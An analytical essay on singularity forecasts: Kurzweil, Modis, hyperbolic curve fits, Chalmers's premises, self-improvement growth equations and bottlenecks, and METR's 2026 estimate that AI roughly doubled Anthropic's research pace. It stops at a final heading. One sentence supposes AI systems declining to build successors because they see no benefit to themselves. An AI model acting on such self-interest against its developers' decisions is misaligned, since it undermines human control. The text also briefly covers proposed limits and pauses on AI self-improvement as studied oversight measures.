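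Most readers would still see a trend if the list of milestones were less regular. The next milestone can't come later than today, so the wait after an event 10,000 years ago is at most 10,000 years. If each wait is a random share of the time remaining until today, anywhere from 5% to 95%, the longest possible wait after an event of a given age is 19 times the shortest. That range covers little more than one factor of ten on a chart that spans nine or ten of them.

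Kurzweil was accused of picking convenient events, so he drew a second chart using 15 lists from other sources, including an encyclopedia, a museum and the astronomer Carl Sagan. This is a fair reply to that charge, but the people who compiled the lists all lived in roughly the same period, so they shared the same bias toward recent events.

The chart also conflicts with Kurzweil's own theory, because he rejected infinite growth. A straight line on these axes means that each wait is a fixed share of the time remaining, so growth is hyperbolic and milestones become infinitely frequent at a definite date. Since the axis counts back from the present, that date is the day he drew the chart. Von Foerster and colleagues used the same kind of axes, but they estimated the end date from the data, noting that the points form a straight line "if (and only if)" the date is right. A fair test of the milestones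 would also estimate the date from the data, then compare the result with those for other end dates.

### Kurzweil's hardware trend

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs Kurzweil's 2045 date as an extrapolation of computer hardware, combined with a guess at how much computing it would take to disrupt society. He didn't get the date from the milestones. Falling computing prices are much better evidence than a list of milestones, because anyone can look up what a machine cost and how fast it ran.

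In *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. At that price, spending $1 trillion a year on computing would add 10²⁶ calculations per second each year, about his estimate for all human brains together. He placed the singularity later, in the mid-2040s, when he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, a billion times more than in the early 2030s.

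A billionfold increase takes about 30 doublings. To fit them into the 13 years from 2032 to 2045, computing per dollar has to double about every five months. If it doubled every 18 months, the 30 doublings would take 45 years, and computing would reach the threshold in about 2077. The lower threshold of one humanity's worth of computing a year puts the date in the early 2030s. The date can therefore move by more than forty years even if everyone agrees that computing will keep getting cheaper.

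### Modis and the S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, thinks that people who extrapolate exponential or hyperbolic curves mistake the early part of a growth process for the whole. Some of the milestone data in Kurzweil's second chart came from Modis, but he has argued since the early 2000s that the singularity cannot happen. In his view, anything that grows in competition for limited resources follows an S-curve and levels off at a ceiling. He has suggested that the complexity of society may already be near its peak. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard textbook on AI, have observed that individual technologies have historically followed S-curves too.

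The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic equation, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/M), where r is the initial growth rate and M is the ceiling. While N is much smaller than M, the bracket is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential. Suppose something starts at 1, doubles every two years at first, and has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Years since start | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
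| 10 | 32 | 31 |
| 12 | 64 | 60 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 |

After 12 years the two curves differ by only 6%, less than the typical error in von Foerster's data, so a forecaster with measurements that rough could not tell which curve the data followed. After 20 years, one curve's value is twice the other's.

This supports Modis's warning, but it also weakens his own forecasts. Data that can't rule out an exponential also can't show where the ceiling is. An S-curve with a ceiling of a million would look exponential for much longer, and the growth before it levelled off could still transform the world. Modis therefore needs evidence about what the limit is, beyond the general claim that everything levels off.

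Kurzweil's theory includes S-curves, so he and Modis disagree about whether a successor technology will always take over in time. In computing, successors have arrived for more than a century. That is decent evidence that another will, but each one depended on engineers finding something that worked, and nothing guarantees that they will find the next. We can also infer little from computing about fields without such a series of successors. Airliners, for example, have flown at roughly the same speed since the 1960s.

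### How the choice of series decides the date

In February 2026 the programmer Cam Pedersen applied von Foerster's method to AI in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*. He got a date of 18 July 2034 and included a countdown precise to the millisecond. He called the exercise "unhinged", but he reported it more honestly than many serious forecasters report theirs.

Pedersen collected five series: scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge; the amount of text a dollar buys from an AI model; the time between major model releases; the share of code written by Copilot, a programming assistant; and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI, meaning abilities that appear unexpectedly. He fitted the hyperbola x = k/(T − t) + c to each series, letting k and c vary between series but using the same T for all.

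This failed at first. The further into the future he put T, the better the overall fit became, because a hyperbola with a very distant end date is nearly a straight line, and straight lines suited most of the data. The best date would always have been the latest one he allowed in the search. So he fitted each series separately and kept only those whose best date fell inside the search range, which left only the count of papers.

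The date 18 July 2034 therefore comes entirely from how often researchers write about emergence. When Pedersen removed that series, the date moved back to the edge of the search range, while removing any other series did not change it. After a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, he corrected them and reran the fit, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond. The Copilot series had only two data points, so the two adjustable constants can match it perfectly for any date.

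Pedersen concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them is accelerating. The constant rate doesn't follow from his data. He took the logarithm of text per dollar before fitting it, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. MMLU scores can't go above 100%, so they have to flatten eventually, however good the models become. His rule of counting only the series that bend toward a date is also risky, because a forecaster who tries enough noisy series will always find some that bend that way by chance.

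### Whether the date marks a change of regime

Pedersen takes 2034, when the curve reaches an infinite number of papers, as the date by which the present pattern has to end, either because something new begins or because the growth levels off. Defenders of other hyperbolic curves interpret their dates the same way. On this view, a curve that fitted well for centuries reflects something real about how the system worked, and its infinity is a sign that the system is about to change.

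If a quantity can't be infinite, it must leave the curve before the curve reaches infinity, so the end date limits how long the trend can last. World population left its curve more than sixty years before that date, by slowing down. A reader in 1960 could not have used the equation to predict when the change would come or which direction it would take. A change of regime is just as compatible with Modis's S-curve as with Vinge's transition, so it doesn't support the singularity prediction without a separate reason to expect a break upward.

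A change of regime can still be enormous. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a half-serious blog post, claims that the singularity has already happened, that it was the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. The industrial revolution transformed human life, made long-range technological forecasts fail, and largely abolished the old limits of distance, but no quantity became infinite. Anyone who accepts this description should count a large but finite break as a singularity, but then needs a criterion for how large it has to be.

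### Checking a chart that gives a date

The first check is what the vertical axis measures. Other people can check figures for prices or population, but a chart of milestones depends on who chose them. If the measure has a maximum, as a test score does, a curve that rises to infinity is the wrong shape for it. If the author has combined several series, we should ask what date each one gives alone, and whether any give no date.

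The next step is to fit other curves to the same data. An exponential has no end date and an S-curve levels off, so if either fits about as well as the hyperbola, the data don't establish a date. The same test applies to newer charts, such as the one in *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, which fits a hyperbola to the length of task that AI systems can complete. Any date should come with a range that accounts for the differences between curves as well as the scatter of the data around a single curve.

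Another test is to hide the recent data and fit the curve again. If hiding the last twenty years moves the predicted date about twenty years earlier, the date is probably just moving forward with the present, as it does on the milestone chart. A stable date is more impressive, but it is not enough to show that the prediction is right. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted their date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Although these estimates converged, nothing happened on the predicted date.

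A reader in 1960 could have found a warning in the mechanism behind the curve. The curve could continue only if growth per person kept rising, which required families to keep having many children as they became richer. Birth rates in the richest countries were a reason to doubt that. An AI chart can be tested the same way, by writing down what feeds back into what and checking whether each link still works. Do the Math's *Watching Population Bomb* (2024) warns against treating a temporary trend as permanent and adds that short extrapolations are safer than long ones.

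Finally, a forecaster can work out what growth the curve requires over the next few years and say in advance what result would make her abandon the curve. Von Foerster's curve required the population to grow by about 1.7% in 1970, 2.1% in 1980 and 2.7% in 1990. If he had promised to withdraw his predicted date if growth fell for ten years in a row, he would have had to withdraw it in the 1970s.

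## Testing the argument from self-improving AI

World population stopped following von Foerster's curve because greater wealth no longer led families to have more children, which broke the feedback loop behind the growth. The intelligence explosion depends on a different loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Companies already use AI for part of this research. To judge the prediction, we need to know whether each round of improvement makes the next one quicker or slower, and what might stop the loop.

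### Three premises

Good first argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design a machine better than itself, and this is hard to dispute. He then assumed that the process would keep going, which doesn't follow. Each machine might build a better successor, but with a smaller improvement each time.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into three premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false:

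1. Within centuries, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Within further decades, there will be superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

All three come with the condition "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. The timescales are longer than Vinge's or Kurzweil's, which makes the claim easier to defend.

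To support the first premise, Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI, because some methods of producing intelligence can't be improved to produce more of it. Parents can't have cleverer children by getting better at conceiving them, and a more accurate copy of a human brain would only be closer to the original. But if the AI comes from machine learning, its makers can improve the learning algorithm and train it for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so this premise looks more plausible than it would if the first human-level AI were a copied brain.

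Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which relies on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence is more than a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. If the gain instead halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine still builds a more intelligent one, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

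Chalmers defended the thesis by pointing out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right. Chalmers noted that the thesis need only hold for a limited run of improvements, perhaps a hundred, if that run ends in superintelligence, but the Turing example is poor evidence even for that many.

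### Doublings that finish within four years

These premises don't determine how fast the later generations would arrive. The best-known calculation assumes that computing speed doubles every two years and that AI systems take over designing the chips they run on. The first doubling would take two years. The designers would then think twice as fast, so the second would take one year, the third six months, and so on. This is hyperbolic growth, and all the doublings would fit within four years. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky, but the idea goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff.

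Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, did a more careful calculation, in which doublings take four years to begin with and the AI researchers cost money. He started the clock when the artificial research community equals the human community of computer scientists, and called that size 1. If c is the size of the community, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is yearly spending, his equations were:

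dc/dt = Rx

dx/dt = 0.173 × cx

In the first equation, the community grows by the number of artificial researchers the money buys. In the second, computing per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. The constant 0.173 makes computing per dollar double every four years while c stays at 1.

For any positive spending, c reaches infinity in a finite time. Solomonoff found that this takes about 4.6 years if R = 1, which is enough to buy a second research community every year at starting prices. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because better chips let each dollar buy more researchers, who then make better chips.

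Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that such results usually show that the equations are breaking down, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in 11 years. He also identified a weak point in the argument, which is that it relies on radically new technologies to keep making computing cheaper. Engineers had kept finding them, but for technologies not yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

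Another optimistic assumption in his equations is that a community of a given size improves chips by the same percentage each year, no matter how many of the good ideas it has already used.

### The equation and its threshold

Economists have an equation that drops this assumption. It comes from Charles Jones's 1995 work on economic growth, and Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how researchers have adapted it to AI:

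dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour it provides for a given amount of computing. L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. Usually they get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.7, doubling the workforce multiplies its output by 2^0.7, or about 1.6.

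The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas run out, an effect economists call fishing out. If β = 0, a workforce of fixed size delivers the same percentage improvement every year. If β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency divides that percentage by 2^0.5, or about 1.4.

With a fixed human workforce, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential. The loop closes when AI systems do the research. Their labour is then the amount of computing, C, multiplied by their efficiency, so L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives:

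dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, we can combine it with δ into a single constant, k, which leaves:

dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β

This is the hyperbolic growth equation when r is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. In other words, the loop speeds up if each doubling of efficiency raises the AI workforce's output more than it raises the difficulty of the next doubling. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2.

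Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the later ones go as follows.

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 70 months | about 93 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months | never finish |
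| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 242 months | never finish |

Yudkowsky's series of two years, one year and six months corresponds to r = 2, where researchers never get in one another's way and ideas never get harder to find. A model by Bostrom that Thorstad cites accelerates nearly as sharply. In it, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months and reaches infinity at 18 months, which matches an r of about 1.8.

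Near the threshold, a small error in λ or β can change whether the doublings ever finish. They finish in about 29 years if r is 1.05, but never if r is 0.95.

Authors define r differently, so it helps to check the definition before using an estimate. Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go, has published papers by Daniel Eth, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden that define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In terms of the exponents above, this is λ/β. Both definitions give 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they usually give different values. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 by the first definition and 1.4 by Forethought's.

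The estimates are rough. Davidson and a co-author announced a paper answering sceptics in a forum post, *Rebooting the singularity*. A reader checked their range for r, taken from earlier work on research productivity, and found that the lower end should have been 0.82, not 0.082. The author agreed. Even the corrected range, 0.82 to 2.42, includes values at which the loop slows down and values at which it runs away.

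The same reader questioned whether running more copies of an AI researcher is like hiring more people. He argued that a thousand copies of one engineer would share all her blind spots, and he expected each added copy to help less. The author replied that a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates, while every copy of a talented engineer is equally talented, and that copies can retrain in different fields. They disagreed about λ, but neither had data on copied researchers, so a λ estimated from human teams could be too high or too low for AI copies.

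Ord adds that such a model describes an efficiency explosion more than an intelligence explosion. It predicts that the amount of AI labour will grow rapidly, but not that any individual system will get cleverer. He thinks it may still be useful as a lower limit, since the systems could also work on raising their intelligence.

### Why generation time matters

The equation treats progress as continuous, with each tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. Real systems improve in steps, because someone has to design, train and test a new model before it can contribute. Ord shows that this delay changes the conditions under which a finite-time singularity is possible.

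Suppose each pass round the loop takes six months and adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after two and a half years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but every figure is finite. If we apply the same rule continuously, capability reaches infinity after six months, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

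Even a more powerful rule would produce only a finite total by any given date, because only a finite number of six-month passes fit before then and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if passes get shorter but never drop below some minimum, even one second.

A finite-time singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink toward zero fast enough that infinitely many passes fit into a finite time. As with doubling times, this happens if each pass takes half as long as the last, but not if the passes take 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3 of a month, 1/4 of a month and so on. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can complete infinitely many stages of a race.

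His theorem combines it with one other condition. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Doing better on one condition can't make up for failing the other. For example, a system that multiplies its capability by a rapidly growing factor in each generation never reaches a singularity if its nth generation takes 1/n months, because those times add up to infinity. A system that adds only 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 to its capability does reach one if its nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 months, because its gains still add up to infinity and its generations all finish within about 101 months.

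Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If every model takes six months to build but each improves on the last by a larger factor, the doubling time falls toward zero while the generation time stays the same. So a chart of shrinking doubling times can't establish a date for the singularity.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI system might take only seconds to redesign its own scaffolding, the software that organizes how a model works on a task. But scaffolding is a small part of what makes AI better, and he expects the gains from redesigning it to run out if the model stays the same. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print advanced chips takes decades. AI may shorten all of these times, but each probably has a minimum. If so, an explosion would more likely be growth that is faster than exponential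 for a while but never heads for infinity.

He describes how this might unfold. At first, human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over the work, each generation takes less time to develop, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once that time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

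Capability can grow a great deal before that ceiling is reached. Suppose each system is twice as capable as its predecessor, the first takes 12 months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. With no minimum build time, capability reaches infinity at month 24. Now suppose every system takes at least a month. The first four take 22.5 months in total, and each later one takes a month. At month 24 capability is 32 times its starting level, and a year later it is about 131,000 times that level.

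The theorem therefore rules out infinite growth in a finite time, which few people in the field expected anyway, but the danger remains. Ord himself points out that if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, we would still get a decade of progress every year. His view that generation times have a minimum is also a judgement about engineering, which the mathematics can't confirm. When many loops of different lengths run at once, it may be hard to say which generation time matters most.

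The result makes an explosion harder to recognize from data. Growth rates that rose by ten percentage points every month would never produce a singularity, though many people would suspect one if AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. A finite run of measurements can't settle what the loop will do later. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how close those times are to a minimum.

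### Measures that can reach infinity

Some quantities can reach infinity without anything strange happening. Engineers often measure reliability as the average time between failures. If a machine improves from failing once in 100 hours to once in 1,000, and eventually never fails, the average time between failures becomes infinite. As a percentage, its reliability has only reached 100%.

Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete half the time, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean a system could do the kind of tasks METR tests, however long, without failing. It might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computation. So even if the hyperbola some people fit to METR's data were correct, the date when it reaches infinity wouldn't be the date of an intelligence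 explosion.

Physicists faced a similar confusion after 1916, when Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole in which the equations became infinite at the event horizon. They took decades to establish that this infinity came from his choice of coordinates, unlike the one at the centre. People who find an infinity in AI data can likewise check whether it remains when they switch to another reasonable measure.

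### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same pattern, because the difficulty lies in the problems, whoever works on them.

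That is a good reason to expect β to be above zero, but it doesn't show that the loop will slow down. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if the research workforce grows fast enough to compensate. Drug research has no such compensation, because new drugs don't add to the research workforce.

Thorstad also uses Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep that pace rose eighteenfold, while the number of transistors, at that pace, grew about three-million-fold. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, and their number had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, the workforce would have grown far more than the required eighteenfold. In the growth equation, β is about a fifth of λ, so r is above 1.

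This calculation leaves out the chip industry's need for ever more expensive factories and the possibility that AI software might run out of good ideas faster than chips did. The growth equation also has no ceiling, even though chips have a physical limit. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that many forecasters expected Moore's law to end this decade or thought it already had. Chalmers answered the general point about limits by arguing that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the highest possible intelligence. Even if he is right, a particular technology, such as silicon chips or neural networks, could reach its limit long before intelligence does.

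Thorstad therefore puts the burden of proof on believers, who have to show that rapid growth would continue through many factors of ten. He thinks they have mostly shown that it could start. This objection succeeds against the strongest versions of the hypothesis. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Davidson and his co-author respond partly by defending a weaker version, which they consider nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to support. Ord's example of a tenfold speed-up shows why a weaker version could still matter.

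### Waiting for chips and experiments

A process can go no faster than its slowest essential part allows. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all. Such an algorithm can get at most ten times faster. AI research has the same problem, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose a project takes eight weeks of thinking and programming and two weeks of experiments. If the thinking and programming became instant, the project would still take two weeks, so it would be only five times faster.

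The equation for r leaves out this limit. It includes labour as the only input to research, which implies that a company with a fixed stock of chips can increase its research effort indefinitely by making its software more efficient. If progress also needs large training runs, more labour may just produce more ideas that are waiting to be tested. Efficient software could reduce the computation each run needs, but if the company uses the savings to train a larger model, the run takes as long as before.

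Whether this bottleneck stops an explosion depends on how far intelligence can replace computing. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully, learn as much from small models as others do from large ones, or find mistakes before starting a run. That would shorten the two weeks as well, unless some results appear only at full scale. The wider economy has other bottlenecks, but AI research could hit this one first.

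In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk (2026) tried to measure how much intelligence helps when experiments take a fixed time. In his simulation, an agent repeatedly chooses an idea to test. Its intelligence is the probability that it picks the most productive idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. An agent that always picked the most productive idea finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, as it might in software, and in 902 units when each test took 100, as it might in a laboratory.

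He also found that an agent that always chose well could be at most ten times faster than one that chose well 10% of the time. But this cap follows from his defining intelligence as a probability, which can't exceed 100%. The simulation also doesn't let a more intelligent agent invent quicker tests, though we would expect it to. His argument about delays is more persuasive. Luuk accepts that delays matter much less in purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, so its loop could run faster than one in drug development, though a training run that lasts months is still a delay.

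### Whether intelligence is one thing

Another objection is that intelligence has too many aspects for any curve to describe. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) complains that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume that all intelligent agents could be ranked on one scale, and that neither discusses intelligence at any length in his books. A system may be excellent at mathematics but poor at judging which questions matter, and there is no obvious way to combine those abilities into a single number.

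Chalmers answered this objection by rewriting his argument without the word "intelligence". The new version requires only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming. If better programmers can write programs that are even better at programming, that ability could grow explosively. Other abilities would increase to the extent that they correlate with it. He thought such a correlation was more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

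This reply saves the argument but makes its conclusion less certain, because an explosion in programming ability might not extend to other important abilities. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer. On other tasks, performance may level off, even with unlimited computing. The systems might overcome this limit by designing new kinds of AI, since a good designer can build a machine with abilities it lacks itself, but the original loop doesn't guarantee that they will.

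Even within a single field, whether growth looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Thorstad cites evidence that computing power applied to chess and Go has risen exponentially while the programs' ratings have risen only linearly. He concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. However, Ord points out that these Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

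The evidence from chess can't show which description is right, but Thorstad raises a fair challenge for anyone who prefers the faster one. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Someone who predicts a thousandfold increase in intelligence should explain what a system at that level could do that a system with a tenth of that intelligence could not.

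### Whether people would let it run

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation. People might decide not to build such systems, or the systems might decline to create successors because they were designed that way or saw no benefit to themselves. Ord lists several ways to restrict the self-improvement loop, including limits on how much capability may increase in a month and compulsory pauses at set levels of capability.

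A forecast from the growth equation doesn't account for these choices, so it can be wrong even if its value for r is right. The choices may also be hard to keep to. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent an intelligence explosion, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

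## Measuring whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI systems do a growing share of the research behind their successors, each year should bring more progress than the last, even without more people or chips. Until recently, outsiders could look for this speedup only in the test scores of released models and the figures that companies chose to publish. In the autumn of 2026, METR got access to Anthropic's internal records and used them to estimate that the company's pace had doubled.

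### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks on the work, according to Mother Jones. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says they began on 12 August and published their report on 5 November. Extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* list what they had access to, including test scores of unreleased models, data on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, counts of merged code and about 15 interviews.

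Their estimate of a doubling compares Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and it covers only well-specified tasks. The range around the estimate (1.3 to 3) and AI's share of the current acceleration (perhaps 80%) are rough judgements. The researchers thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

The main evidence in the public version comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI. Epoch AI, a research institute, built the original index to score models on one scale even if they took different tests. It combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and adjusts for their difficulty. The score is roughly logarithmic, like an Elo rating, so progress at a constant pace is a straight line, and "twice as fast" means the line has become twice as steep.

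Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate has grown as new models have been added. Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its September report on Claude Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 in its report on Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express describes three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

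The case for a lasting change of pace depends on those unreleased models, which nobody outside the company can test. Zvi Mowshowitz, who was not surprised by the report, concedes in thezvi that the public models alone would fit a pattern in which progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

The ratio also depends on the baseline. METR warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index rose 10 points a year then and rises 19 now, for a ratio of 1.9. If a normal year would have brought 13 points, the ratio falls to about 1.5, even though the index is still rising 19 points a year. METR also gave reasons it might have erred in the other direction, including the possibility that further automation will speed up progress again.

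### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and tell readers that these conclusions rested partly on hidden material. Infobae notes that METR admitted the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret the data, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

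Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the same day that he had reached many of the same conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine precisely. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other companies how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

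The defence is reasonable, but the 80% is a weaker figure than the 1.9. The public can at least see what kind of measurement produced the 1.9. The 80% is a guess about causes, and much of the evidence that could support it is missing.

METR's independence is also open to question. It takes no payment from AI companies, although they have given it access and free use of their models. Mother Jones reports that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR disclosed this and said its updated rules would require such a person to step aside. Critics point out that METR needs Anthropic's cooperation for any future visit. None of this shows the estimate is wrong, but nobody else has had the access needed to repeat it.

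### How a doubling becomes a 1.7-fold effect

Five days after the report, forecasters at the AI Futures Project wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that METR's figures imply that progress is 1.7 times as fast with AI's help as it would otherwise be. They revised their forecasts largely in response to this number.

We can check it with one line of arithmetic. Separate causes of a speed-up multiply. If AI made progress *a* times as fast and everything else made it *b* times as fast, then *a* × *b* = 2. To give AI 80% of the acceleration, we give it 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale:

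a = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

b = 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15

The two factors multiply to 2. A simpler method attributes 80% of the extra speed to AI, which makes *a* equal to 1.8, so the choice of method hardly matters. With the first method, starting from the measured 1.9 instead of the rounded 2 gives 1.67. The uncertainty in METR's own numbers matters much more than the method or the rounding.

| Total speed-up | AI effect if its share is 60% | AI effect if its share is 80% |
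|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.17 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.93 | 2.41 |

The 1.7 figure is therefore calculated correctly, but from two rough inputs, and anything from about 1.2 to 2.4 is compatible with what METR wrote. Even the low end would be a real effect. But the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, so much of the project's surprise depends on the true value being near the middle of the table.

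Lifland and colleagues also stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive. The growth equation from the last section shows why. Suppose half of Anthropic's normal progress comes from adding computing power, at a rate that AI hasn't changed. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, the other half has to go 2.4 times as fast. If researchers get in one another's way enough that λ = 0.7, this takes about 3.5 times as much research labour.

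Anthropic's staff claim far more than that. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. On the assumptions above, a twelvefold increase in labour would make total progress about 3.3 times as fast, a larger speedup than any METR considers likely. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

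METR (2026) had already questioned such surveys in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. In METR's own survey of 349 technical workers (summarized in METR's *Featured Research*), the median worker thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR doubted that estimate too.

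### Whether Anthropic's own finding conflicts with METR's

In September 2026, Anthropic wrote in a system card (the technical report that comes with a new model) that it had found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. Two months later, newspapers reported that METR had found a doubling. The two statements are about different quantities, so they don't contradict each other.

METR's doubling includes speed-up from all causes. Its estimate of the part due to AI works out at a factor of about 1.7, less than a doubling. Anthropic also required the doubling to be sustained, whereas METR described the pace in October. METR also had data from models that had only just finished training. If we take both documents at face value, AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably by the autumn but had probably not yet doubled its pace.

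The margin is thin, since a total speed-up of 3 would put the AI effect well above 2. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but says her colleagues did the investigation, read the report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Such a dispute was likely because the threshold depends on how much of a speed-up is due to AI, which nobody can measure directly.

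### What the companies count

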